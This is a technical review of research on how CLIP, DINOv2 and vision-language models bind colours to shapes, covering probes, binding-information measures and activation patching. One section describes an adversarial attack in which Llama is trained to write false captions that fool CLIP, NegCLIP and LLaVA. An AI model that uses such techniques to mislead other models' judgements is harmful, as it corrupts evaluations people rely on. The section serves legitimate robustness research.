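Caption matching compares an image vector with a caption vector, so CLIP could fail because either vector lacks information about which colour belongs to which object, or because both contain it in forms that don't match. To distinguish these possibilities, Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. For each kind of object, they trained one linear probe on CLIP's image vectors and another on its caption vectors. The cube probes, for example, had to identify the cube's colour in scenes that also contained another object. The test scenes contained pairs of coloured objects that had not appeared together in the probes' training data, although each coloured object had appeared there with other objects.

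| Images | Probe on image vector | Probe on caption vector | Caption matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR shapes | 96% | 100% | 56% |
| PUG:SPAR animals | 99% | 99% | 51% |
| PUG:SPARE animals | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The result for PUG:SPAR is the least informative. The animal on the left is always blue or grass-textured and the one on the right is always red or stone-textured, so a probe can predict the attribute from the animal's position. Koishigarina and colleagues made PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut, and the probes did almost as well on it.

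The paper compares the probes with random guessing among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. A stricter baseline would use both colours in the scene but guess which object has which. It would be right half the time on PUG:SPARE and 56% of the time on CLEVR, where the two objects share a colour in one scene in eight. The probes on CLIP's vectors clearly beat this baseline too.

But a probe can find pairings that a model was never trained to keep. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to report which attributes were present, and probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh later probed untrained encoders in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) and recovered the objects in 71% of images and 60% of captions, compared with 96% and 100% for CLIP. Probes recover the pairings more often from CLIP,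 but this does not show that CLIP uses them.

Crowded scenes reduce probe accuracy more for images than for captions. When Koishigarina and colleagues raised the number of objects in CLEVR scenes from two to ten, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% on image vectors but stayed above 80% on caption vectors. They suggest that captions keep objects apart by giving each its own words, whereas an image encoder first has to separate them. The scoring also became stricter, because a scene could now contain several cubes and the probe had to predict all their colours.

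They also used Campbell and colleagues' conjunctive search task. Each image contained green spheres and red cubes, and half the images also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on the image vector detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. CLIP scored at chance when choosing between captions with and without the red sphere. Classifiers on an untrained encoder's image vectors also scored at chance. Each classifier was trained on 800 images that all had the same number of objects, so it had far more guidance than a model given the task without training examples.

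### What a single matrix can correct

If both vectors contain the pairing in different forms, a translation between the forms should restore caption matching. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore multiplied each caption vector by a matrix before comparing it with the image vector:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{image}} \cdot (A\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{caption}}).$$

Training changed only the matrix *A* and rewarded high scores for true captions and low scores for swapped ones. In the version of CLIP used for the synthetic images, *A* has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP itself. Accuracy on test scenes rose from 58% to 95% for CLEVR and from 50% to 94% for PUG:SPARE. The image probes and caption probes also became more alike after the correction, with the cosine similarity between their weights rising from between 0.09 and 0.20 to between 0.65 and 0.78.

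This is good evidence that a mismatch, rather than missing information, caused the failures on these images. The evidence from photographs is harder to interpret because those benchmarks contain scrambled captions. CLIP's image vectors lie in a separate region from its caption vectors, so all the image vectors share a common component, whatever the images show. A matrix could learn to turn the vectors of scrambled captions away from that component, which would lower their scores for every image. The scores below suggest that something like this happens. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained with scrambled captions.

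| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | Matrix, trained with scrambled captions | Matrix, trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attributes | 63% | 71% | 69% | 64% |
| ARO relations | 63% | 81% | 82% | 59% |
| ARO word order (COCO photographs) | 48% | 86% | 81% | 32% |
| SugarCrepe swaps | 62% | 75% | 74% | 69% |

Scrambled training captions made a difference of 49 points on word order but only 5 on SugarCrepe's more fluent swaps, so much of the improvement on word order seems to come from learning to recognise scrambled text. The matrix also reduced CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in ImageNet photographs, from 56% to 46% after training on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

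More seriously, the correction fails on coloured objects that never occur in training. Koishigarina and colleagues found this using Lewis and colleagues' division of the CLEVR scenes, in which a model might be tested on brown cubes after training on brown spheres and red cubes but no brown cubes. The matrix scored 1.29%, and Lewis and colleagues' retrained CLIP had scored 0.25%. When every coloured object occurred in training, the matrix scored 94.3% on the same scenes. It had evidently learned to translate particular objects rather than a rule for combining colours and shapes.

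### How CLIP builds a scene vector

Uselis and colleagues looked for the reason in how CLIP builds its vectors. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it. The sum of two object vectors was a good approximation of the vector for a scene with both objects. For PUG:SPARE, the sums accounted for 84% of the variation in image vectors and 92% in a set of synthetic captions, once the estimates allowed for each object's position. The approximation also held, less closely, for 625 AI-generated product photographs of two patterned objects. The nearest match to a sum was the right scene in 54% of cases, compared with 0.16% by chance.

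Subtracting the vector for a red cube from a scene's vector and adding the one for a blue cube should therefore give the vector of the same scene with the cube now blue. In CLEVR scenes whose objects shared no features, the result was always closest to the intended scene. When the two objects shared a colour or a shape, the result was closest to the intended scene only 38% of the time, and 14% with flat shapes. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the shared feature makes it hard to remove one object without disturbing the other. Campbell and colleagues proposed this kind of interference for scenes with many feature triplets.

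A sum of objects can keep the pairing that a sum of features loses, but only if the object vectors are more than sums of features themselves. In CLIP, each object vector is roughly a colour vector plus a shape vector plus a remainder that belongs to the combination:

$$\mathbf{o}(\text{red, square}) = \mathbf{c}_{\text{red}} + \mathbf{s}_{\text{square}} + \mathbf{r}(\text{red, square}).$$

Now consider the captions "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle". Subtracting the second caption's vector from the first cancels every colour and shape vector and leaves only remainders:

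$$\mathbf{r}(\text{red, square}) + \mathbf{r}(\text{blue, circle}) - \mathbf{r}(\text{blue, square}) - \mathbf{r}(\text{red, circle}).$$

Likewise, the features common to both images can favour one caption, but they favour it equally for both images, so CLIP can match both images correctly only if the image remainders align with the caption remainders. These remainders are a small part of the vectors. In PUG:SPARE, colour and animal alone account for 71% of the variation in image vectors, only 13 percentage points less than whole objects do.

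The remainders are small, but they contain the pairing. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average vectors for single features from the image vectors, probe accuracy for colours and shapes fell from 94% to 5%, but probes still identified 85% of the objects. Subtracting the object vectors made both kinds of probe fail.

Uselis and colleagues then tested whether the remainders follow a rule by training small networks to predict CLIP's scene vector from a list of the colours and shapes in the scene. They varied the share of possible objects seen in training from 10% to 90%, and tested the networks on scenes containing only unseen objects. If CLIP combined features in a simple way, a network should learn the method from some objects and apply it to the rest. The predicted vectors contained the right features with over 80% accuracy once the network had seen more than 30% of the objects,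 but they seldom contained the right objects. Object accuracy for CLIP's image vectors never exceeded 20%, even with 4,096 hidden units. Two methods based on decision trees did no better.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines features in a complicated way, close to a separate solution for each combination, and they argue that this explains the mismatch. If both encoders had learned the same simple rule, their outputs would match even for unseen objects, but memorising many separate cases would not make them match on a new one. This explanation is plausible and fits the correction matrix's failure on unseen objects, but it is still an inference. "Complicated" here means only that these particular methods could not predict the vectors. CLIP also mismatches captions about red cubes and blue spheres, which are familiar to a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images.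 For these objects, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' simpler explanation, that training does little to make the encoders agree about pairings, may be sufficient.

### A simpler rule in small models

To find out whether the two-encoder design itself causes the problem, Uselis and colleagues trained small models with that design from scratch. Each had one encoder for scenes of up to two objects and another for queries, which named a feature or an object. They trained the models on some of the possible objects and tested them on scenes made only of the others. To score well, a model had to distinguish the objects in a scene from those formed by swapping their features.

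The models learned to bind unseen objects if they were trained on enough others. With 400 possible objects, they needed to train on about half. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000 (three features with 50 values each), performance jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%. As the number of possible objects grows, the required share falls, but the number of objects needed for training still rises, from about 200 to tens of thousands.

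In these models, even a small network could predict the scene vectors for unseen objects. Uselis and colleagues then compared three explicit formulas. The first only adds a vector for each feature, and it recovered the features but not the objects. The second also multiplies the vectors for each object's features, entry by entry:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(\mathbf{c}_i + \mathbf{s}_i\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{2} \mathbf{c}'_i \odot \mathbf{s}'_i.$$

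Here $\mathbf{c}_i$ and $\mathbf{s}_i$ are the vectors for the colour and shape of object *i*, the primed vectors are a second set that also depends on whether the object comes first or second, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. This formula recovered objects that it had not been fitted to. A third formula replaces the two separate products with one product of all four features in the scene, and it did best, especially with many possible objects. Across about 500 trained models, those that generalised better also fitted this formula better. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the third formula to CLIP and to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, it recovered features but almost no objects.

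These experiments show that a model with two encoders and one vector per input can learn to bind, but they don't isolate what CLIP lacks. Besides wide coverage of objects, the small models had training with swapped objects as wrong answers, which ordinary CLIP training rarely includes. In the main experiments, the scene encoder also received symbols with markers around each object, so it did not have to work out which features belonged together. Uselis and colleagues repeated the work with pixels, using coloured squares with coloured borders, and found the same pattern even when the squares were noisy and overlapped. Colour and shape in photographs remain untested because no photographic dataset systematically covers their combinations.

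### Captions written to deceive CLIP

Swapped captions are a fixed test, but researchers can also search for the false captions that a particular model scores highest. Ahn and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, rewrite captions of COCO photographs so that CLIP would score the new version above the original. This is an adversarial attack on the text, with the image left unchanged. An attempt counted as a success only if it also met three conditions: other language models classified the new caption as not following from the original, the number of changed words stayed below about half the length of an average caption, and the new caption did not rely on tricks such as adding "not".

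The attack succeeded 7% of the time with one attempt per caption and 19% with four. Ahn and colleagues then trained Llama on a varied selection of its own successes from 64 attempts per caption, which raised the four-attempt rate to 42%. The same method succeeded 41% of the time against NegCLIP, so training on scrambled captions had given almost no protection. Captions that Llama had selected for their effect on CLIP also worked against other models, and succeeded against NegCLIP 25% of the time.

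It is unclear how much of this is misbinding. One of Ahn and colleagues' prompts asks for a swap that tests binding, such as exchanging the colours of a red apple and a purple grape, but they don't report its success rate separately. The 42% comes from an open prompt that allows any kind of change, and prompts that prescribed the type of edit, including swaps, succeeded less often. Many of the successful captions introduce something new. One, for instance, replaces reaching for keys with accidentally typing an email, which doesn't move a feature from one object to another. Some successes may not even be errors, because the check for falsehood compares the new caption only with the old one, and a caption that adds a true detail doesn't follow from the original. However, people mostly agreed with the check on a sample of 50 video captions.

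### From CLIP to models that read patch tokens

LLaVA-1.5 uses only CLIP's patch tokens, so the mismatch between image and caption vectors does not affect its answers. Caption matching is also awkward to apply to such models because they produce text rather than a similarity between two vectors. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* notes that this makes them hard to evaluate on Winoground.

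Ahn and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 whether an image matched a caption and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Their attack succeeded 36% of the time, not much less than against CLIP. Evidently, a model can still prefer false captions when it has access to every patch token. However, the result provides little evidence about binding because the edits were not limited to swaps.

The probes are more informative about VLMs than the matching scores. Koishigarina and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on Campbell and colleagues' conjunctive search, although a linear classifier could find the target from the image vector of the same type of encoder. This suggests that LLaVA fails to use information that its encoder has, but the comparison is uneven because the classifier was trained for that one search and LLaVA was not. CLIP computes its image vector from the patch tokens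 of earlier layers, so any pairing in that vector must have been present somewhere in the encoder. A probe on the final vector cannot show which tokens held the pairing, or whether it is still in the patch tokens that LLaVA receives.

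## Measuring binding information in image encoders

Probe accuracies are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the number of objects in a scene and the chance of guessing correctly. Huang and colleagues therefore measure binding in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. They estimate how much an encoder's output reduces uncertainty about a scene's objects, then subtract the part due to information about features.

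### Binding as information

Let *F* be the feature code of a scene, *O* its object code and *Z* the encoder's output. The entropy *H*(*O*) is the average number of bits needed to specify the objects if one knows only how the scenes were generated. *H*(*O*|*Z*) is the number still needed when *Z* is known. Binding information is the difference:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O\mid Z).$$

If a scene is equally likely to be a red square with a blue circle or a blue square with a red circle, *H*(*O*) is one bit. The feature code is the same for both scenes, so only a representation that records which color goes with which shape contains that bit.

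In most datasets the features vary too, so *I*(*O*;*Z*) includes information about features. Suppose the scene can contain any two of the four possible objects, which allows six scenes. In four of them the two objects share a colour or a shape, and the feature code alone identifies the scene. For example, if red, square and circle are present but blue is not, the objects must be a red square and a red circle. The other two scenes are the ambiguous pair from before. *H*(*O*) is now 2.58 bits, and the feature code supplies 2.25 of them. A representation with no information about pairing could therefore score 87%.

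The conditional version removes this credit:

$$I(O;Z\mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

The subtraction works because the object code always determines the feature code. In the six-scene example, no representation can score more than a third of a bit, because a third of the scenes are ambiguous and each of those needs one bit.

### From a probe's loss to a bound

Nobody can calculate *H*(*O*|*Z*) directly for a large network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with probes that output probabilities. A probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the correct answer. This loss has two parts:

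$$\text{loss} = H(O\mid Z) + D.$$

*D* measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the best possible ones given *Z*, and it is never negative. The loss on new images is therefore at least *H*(*O*|*Z*), apart from sampling error, so *H*(*O*) minus the loss is a lower bound on the binding information. In the case with two scenes, a probe that always gives the correct scene a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits, so *Z* contains at least 0.85 bits of binding information. A probe that always gives each scene a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit, which makes the lower bound zero, but a better probe might still recover the pairing.

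A scene with many objects has too many possible object codes for a probe to give each its own output. Huang and colleagues instead train one probe for each possible object and put the objects in a fixed order. Each probe receives *Z* and the correct answers for all earlier objects. Multiplying the probes' probabilities gives the probability of the whole scene, so their losses add up to the scene's loss.

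### Summary token and patch tokens

The main experiment used the large version of DINOv2 and a synthetic dataset called ColorShape, whose eight colours and eight shapes combine into 64 different objects. Each image used six of the colours and six of the shapes. It contained 18 of the 36 possible objects, with every chosen colour and shape appearing at least once. For a given set of colours and shapes, about 8.06 billion selections of 18 objects meet this condition, which amounts to 32.9 bits. The test images used 131 different sets of colours and shapes, which added 7.0 bits and brought *H*(*O*) to 39.9 bits. None of these sets appeared in the probes' training images.

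| Probe and input | Binding information | Share of total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary token | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, summary token | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Deep network, summary token | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| Attention, all patch tokens | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

Nearly all the information the linear probe found was about features. The probe was right about 82% of the individual objects, compared with 72% for always answering "absent", so accuracy alone would have made the result look better than it was.

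Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary token encodes less than half of the binding information. Strictly, 48.5% is a lower bound, but they argue that it is close to the true value because the deep network found only 1.5 bits more than the quadratic probe, despite having about 46 times as many parameters. The last column is not a strict bound, because a weak feature probe makes it too high. Even a perfect feature probe, however, would have lowered the 94.1% only to about 91%.

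The attention probe learns a query for each possible object, compares it with every patch token and takes a weighted average of the tokens. A quadratic probe then takes that average as input. When the object was in the image, one of its patches almost always had the highest weight. So the patch tokens hold most of the pairings in a form that a probe can extract once it selects the right patches.

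*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) reports a similar gap in SigLIP, an encoder trained, like CLIP, on images and captions. A probe passed only if it identified the colour and shape of one target among 10 to 50 distractors, both in the original image and in an edited copy where the target had swapped its colour or shape with another object. Probes on the summary vector and on the average of all patch tokens passed 3.2% and 3.5% of the time, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A probe that could learn where to attend passed 93.5% of the time, and one that received the target's location passed 99.3%. The same probes were almost perfect when the target was alone, so the difficulty came from the other objects. Averaging explains much of this difficulty, because a target that covers four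 of the 729 patches contributes only about 0.5% of the average.

The difference was smaller for photographs. Each pair of questions asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the upper and the lower animal. The probe that used the question to direct its attention answered both correctly 17% of the time, compared with about 4% for probes on whole-image vectors. Even with the objects' locations supplied, the score was only 33%, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute largely to unreliable colour labels and objects with several colours.

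### What the quadratic structure means

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector by a weight and adds the results. A quadratic probe also multiplies entries by each other, so its score for a vector *x* is

$$x^\top W x + b.$$

If the summary token had a separate direction for each combination of features, such as "red square", a linear probe could detect those combinations. The probe's failure therefore suggests that the token has no such code, at least for scenes with 18 objects.

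A vector can contain a pairing that a quadratic probe can read but a linear probe can't. Suppose a scene has one red and one blue object, one of them a square and the other a circle, and the vector records the position of each colour and each shape as (1, 0) for left or (0, 1) for right. The scene contains a red square if red and square are in the same position. A linear probe adds one number for red's position and one for the square's position. The scores for left-left and right-right then have the same total as those for left-right and right-left, so the two matching cases cannot both score higher than the two mismatched ones. A quadratic probe can multiply the two positions entry by entry and add the products, which gives 1 when they match and 0 when they don't.

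Huang and colleagues tested for a general rule of this kind by making the probes share weights. All probes for red objects used the same colour matrix *U*, and all probes for squares used the same shape matrix *V*:

$$\text{score} = (U_{\text{colour}}\,x)\cdot(V_{\text{shape}}\,x) + b.$$

These probes recovered 15.5 bits with a sixth of the parameters, compared with 17.9 bits for separate quadratic probes. Most of the pairing information that quadratic probes can recover therefore follows the same rule across colours and shapes. Huang and colleagues call this a conjunctive encoding based on features. However, the position code in the example is compositional and fits the same formula, so the result does not show which kind of code the encoder uses.

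### Occlusion, photographs and resolution

For their other comparisons, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the patch tokens, so these results show how well whole-image vectors encode binding. The individual patch tokens may contain much more binding information.

In one test on CLEVR scenes, moving the camera varied the amount of occlusion. From a low angle, where objects hid one another most, the vectors from DINOv2-Large contained 45.0% of the binding information beyond features. The share increased with each rise in camera height and reached 58.7% at the highest position. Changing the camera angle also changes how the shapes look, so occlusion may not account for the whole difference.

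The next comparison included photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with labelled objects and attributes. One version paired 20 kinds of object with 20 colours, and the other paired them with 20 common attributes. The figures are again shares of the binding information beyond features:

| Encoder and input size | ColorShape | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
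| DINOv2-Large | 41.8% | 61.0% | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| CLIP, 224 pixels | 47.7% | 68.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 56.4% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 45.6% |

The scores for photographs are broadly similar to those for ColorShape, but the comparison is rough. Huang and colleagues could count the possible synthetic scenes exactly, but for photographs they had to assume that objects occur independently, which is unrealistic for streets or kitchens. Higher resolution raised CLIP's scores in all four columns, though by less than one percentage point in two of them.

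### Which patches form one object

Binding also involves grouping the parts of an object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether encoders record which patches belong to the same object. Their probe takes two patch tokens, *x* and *y*, and calculates

$$P(\text{same object}) = \sigma(x^\top W y + b),$$

where σ turns the score into a probability. A linear probe did worse, as one would expect, because it scores the two patches separately and adds the scores, so it cannot check whether they match. A probe that first assigned each patch to a class such as "car" also did worse, which suggests that the tokens contain more than the kind of object.

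Li and colleagues trained the probes on photographs with outlined objects. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The table shows the best result for each encoder:

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching different views of the same image | 90.2% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Naming the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
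| MAE ViT-L | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that some training methods teach encoders to group patches, while MAE does so only weakly. A simple distance-threshold rule reached 77.2%, slightly more than MAE, but it is unclear from the paper whether the rule used distance in the image or between the patch vectors.

To test what the signal does, researchers used the probe's matrix to isolate the part of each token that distinguishes objects, then shuffled those parts among the image's patches. They retrained a small network to outline individual objects from the altered tokens, and its score for overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. DINOv2's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead moved each patch's signal to the average for its object, the outline score rose from 35.1% to 37.0%.

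This is evidence that the isolated part contains useful information, but shuffling may also have damaged information about colour or texture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only assume a clean separation between features and grouping, and that they have not shown that grouping improves performance on other tasks. A useful control would shuffle a part of each token that is equally large but has little to do with objects.

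Grouping patches into objects is a different task from assigning features to those objects. A perfect same-object signal would show that forty patches form one object, but not that the object is square. A summary token might encode "red square" without recording which patches the square covers. Grouping can support feature assignment because it determines which patches a later stage should combine. But 90% accuracy at judging whether two patches belong to the same object does not mean that 90% of colours are attached to the right shapes.

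### Nearness and similarity

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, repeated the same-object test with balanced numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. When Singal compared objects of similar size, the probability that the probe linked two patches still fell with the distance *d* between them, roughly as

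$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The decline appeared with three types of probe, but its size depended on the type, ranging from 0.19 to 0.44 in another test of DINOv3.

Singal also found that the probes confused two objects of the same class more often than two objects of different classes. The difference was 12 to 14 percentage points, about twice what similarity between the patch vectors alone would produce. Li and colleagues saw the same tendency in an image with two identical red cars, which the signal separated in DINOv2's middle layers but increasingly merged towards the final layers. This matters for binding errors because a model must tell objects of the same class apart by colour or position.

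A shape's outline also contributes to grouping. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained same-object probes on images of two identical blobs, so the probes could not tell the blobs apart by appearance. Accuracy was usually higher for intact blobs than for versions with rotated or rearranged patches, but it was far above the 50% expected from guessing for both. Disabling attention heads that follow continuous outlines often lowered accuracy more for the intact blobs than for the scrambled ones. The encoders therefore seem to combine several cues, including outline and nearness.

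In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) removed nearness as a cue by comparing pairs of patches from one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, keeping the distance and direction between patches the same. They compared the encoder's own vectors directly, without training a probe. Their score is the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.50. In eight encoders, similarity between patch vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63, while the best comparison based on queries, keys or attention weights scored 0.62 to 0.81. Information about individual objects is evidently easier to find in the queries, keys or attention weights of some attention heads than in the patch vectors.

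MAE scored 0.81 on this test, level with DINOv3. The encoders were smaller than those Li and colleagues used, and the test was different, so the results do not directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that MAE's weak result with the same-object probe is partly due to how it stores the information.

### Whether the probe does the binding

A strong probe might work out the pairings itself. Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can contain more binding information than the layer before it, so the raw pixels contain the most, and they contain all of it if every object is visible. A sufficiently powerful probe could then recover every pairing from the pixels, but it would itself be a vision system. Comparisons between encoders are informative only because the probes are limited, and a figure such as 92.2% depends on both the encoder and the probe.

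For the summary token, the probes' performance probably comes mostly from how the token encodes binding, rather than from the probes' own computation. The deep network did little better than the quadratic probe, and the quadratic probe did little worse when it had to use a common rule. A probe that solved the problem by brute force should have benefited more from extra parameters. All the probes were also tested on sets of colours and shapes that were absent from their training images.

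The attention probe is harder to judge. Selecting one object's patches already separates its features from those of other objects, and the probe's quadratic step can then combine colour and shape, so the encoder only needs to have put both in the same tokens. That can be hard if an object covers many patches, but it is much easier if the object is small. In Michalkiewicz and colleagues' main test, the target was 14 pixels across, the width of one patch, so its colour and shape could reach the encoder in the same few patches.

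Probing an untrained encoder in the same way would help show how much training adds. Huang and colleagues don't report this comparison, but Uselis and colleagues' probes recovered many objects even from untrained encoders. Sabri and colleagues found that one measure of where an attention head attends was close to chance in an untrained network, which is evidence that the trained encoder had learned to separate objects.

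Selection by a probe counts as binding under Huang and colleagues' definition, but a stricter definition would require the encoder to make the pairing explicit. The looser definition may be enough for a VLM, because its language model also has attention and could in principle select an object's tokens much as the probe does.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's later stages, which were not trained for this one task as the probes were, may not be able to access the information that the probes decode. High probe scores therefore make it less likely that the encoder has lost the pairings, but they don't show that a VLM uses them. Showing that requires changing the pairings inside the model and checking whether its answer changes.

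## Interventions that trace binding inside vision-language models

In an intervention study, researchers change a model's internal vectors while it processes an input and check whether its answer changes as predicted.

### Binding IDs in language models

This line of work began with text-only models. If a prompt states that Ann has a pear and Ben has a plum, the model needs a way to retrieve the plum when asked about Ben. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do language models bind entities in context?*, discovered what they call *binding IDs*. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) explains that a binding ID is a vector that tracks which attribute belongs to which entity but contains no information about what either one is. The model adds it to the vectors of the relevant words, so "Ben" and "plum" would share one ID and "Ann" and "pear" another. Altering the IDs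 makes the model give systematically wrong pairings. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reported a related mechanism in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The models they studied convert words into abstract variables, work with the variables, and convert them back into words.

### How activation patching works

The main method for testing such mechanisms is *activation patching*, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input. For example, an experimenter gives the model an image with an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, along with the unfinished caption "There is an orange triangle and a", which the model should continue with "purple". The experimenter also runs the model on an image with the triangles swapped, then repeats the first run with one activation copied from the second. Nothing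 else differs from the first run, so any change in the output comes from that activation.

The copied activation is often the output of one *attention head*. Each layer has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, so different heads can pass on different information.

The patching score uses *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next words. Let *L* be a logit in the ordinary run and *L′* the same logit after patching. If the experimenter predicts that the patch will make the model answer "orange", the score is

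$$s = (L'_{\text{orange}} - L'_{\text{purple}}) - (L_{\text{orange}} - L_{\text{purple}}).$$

Suppose "purple" has a logit of 9 and "orange" a logit of 5 in the ordinary run, and patching changes these to 7 and 6. The score is (6 − 7) − (5 − 9) = 3. The patch has shifted the logit difference three points towards "orange", but the model still answers "purple", so a positive score doesn't mean that the answer changed.

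A head with a low score may still be important. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) disabled single heads while models named the main object in a photograph. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference. They suspect that other heads make up for the disabled one. The task involved only one main object, so it did not test binding, but the result explains why researchers usually edit many heads at once.

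### Three stages in Qwen2-VL

Assouel and colleagues used patching to study Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model whose language model has 28 layers. The model saw several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and had to describe the one the caption left out. The researchers found that it does this with *position IDs*, internal markers of where objects are, which it computes and uses in three stages.

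The caption tokens for "orange triangle" first retrieve that triangle's position from the image. To find the attention heads involved, Assouel and colleagues patched the activations at the caption's colour word with those from an image in which the triangles were swapped. The word then carried the position of the purple triangle, so the model should treat that triangle as already described and name the orange one again. The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 15 to 17, and on average they attended from the words for an object to that object's image patches.

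At the last word of the caption, heads in about layers 18 to 21 then compute the position of the object to describe next. The missing triangle is purple in both images, but in the swapped image it is on the left, where the original image has an orange triangle. Copying the heads' output from the swapped image pushed the model towards "orange". This is strong evidence that the heads carry a position rather than a colour, because a head that carried the missing triangle's colour would have passed on the same information for both images. These heads attended mostly to the caption's description of the previous object, as one would expect if they use it to determine which objects the caption has already covered.

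Finally, attention heads in about layers 21 to 27 use the position ID to fetch the object's colour and shape. They attend mainly to the image patches of the object the model is about to describe. In the test of this step, the second image had a pink triangle in place of the purple one, and copying these heads' output from that image pushed the model towards "pink". Copying position alone would have had no effect, because the missing triangle was in the same place in both images.

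### Swapping the positions of two objects

If the late heads find an object by its position ID, swapping two objects' IDs should make the model report the wrong colour. Assouel and colleagues tested this on images of four objects in a two-by-two grid, each with its own colour and shape. The model had to complete a sentence such as "In this image, the color of the square is".

They edited the keys, which determine where attention goes. Let *x*_A and *x*_B be the average keys of the patches at positions A and B in an image. The average difference across images is

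$$D_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}_x[x_B - x_A].$$

They added this vector to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B.

The averaging is meant to remove the objects' own features. Suppose that each key is the sum of a position vector *p* and a feature vector *f*. If every object occurs equally often at A and B, the feature vectors cancel and leave *p*_B − *p*_A. Adding this difference to the key at A gives

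$$(p_A + f) + (p_B - p_A) = p_B + f.$$

The object keeps its features but has the other object's position vector. When a late attention head uses the square's position to select patches, it now selects the other object's patches and retrieves that object's colour.

When Assouel and colleagues applied the edit from layer 21 to the end of the model, it had the predicted effect 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. It was far less effective in the layers before 21, which fits their account. It was also far less effective when they applied it to all layers at once, which is harder to explain because those include the layers where the edit works.

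The position IDs also have an order. When Assouel and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL-7B to list the four objects in a two-by-two grid, it always listed the top row and then the bottom row, each from left to right. Swapping the first object's position ID with another object's made the model start with that other object every time. With irregular arrangements, the order was less consistent.

### Other models and tasks

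In the conference version of *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to seven open models from the Qwen and LLaVA families, with up to 32 billion parameters. All seven showed the same sequence of stages. The layer ranges for Qwen2-VL differ slightly from those in the earlier version, with layers 12 to 16 fetching positions, layers 18 and 19 selecting the next one, and layers 20 to 27 retrieving features.

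The keys contain position information of their own, so a position ID is not just the language model's built-in signal for each token's place in the sequence. These models add that signal by rotating their queries and keys by an amount that depends on the token's place. In the new version, Assouel and colleagues edited the keys before this rotation, and the swap was still highly effective in all six models they tested. It is unknown how much of the keys' position information comes from other built-in signals, such as those in the image encoder.

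They also tested whether the IDs encode an object's position in the image or its position relative to the other objects. They placed a two-by-two block of objects in different parts of a three-by-three grid, so the object at the centre of the grid could be the lower right of the block in one image and the upper left in another. They copied the central object's ID from one image to another and checked which object the model named. The Qwen models tended to name the object with the same position in the block, so their IDs mostly encode relative position. This preference was weaker in the LLaVA models.

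Results were similar on more realistic images, a set of 200 rendered scenes that each showed two coloured animals on a beach, in a desert or in a museum. For every stage and model, replacing one side's ID with the other's redirected the model to the other animal more than 79% of the time. This figure is for the best of many combinations of edit strength and number of heads, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

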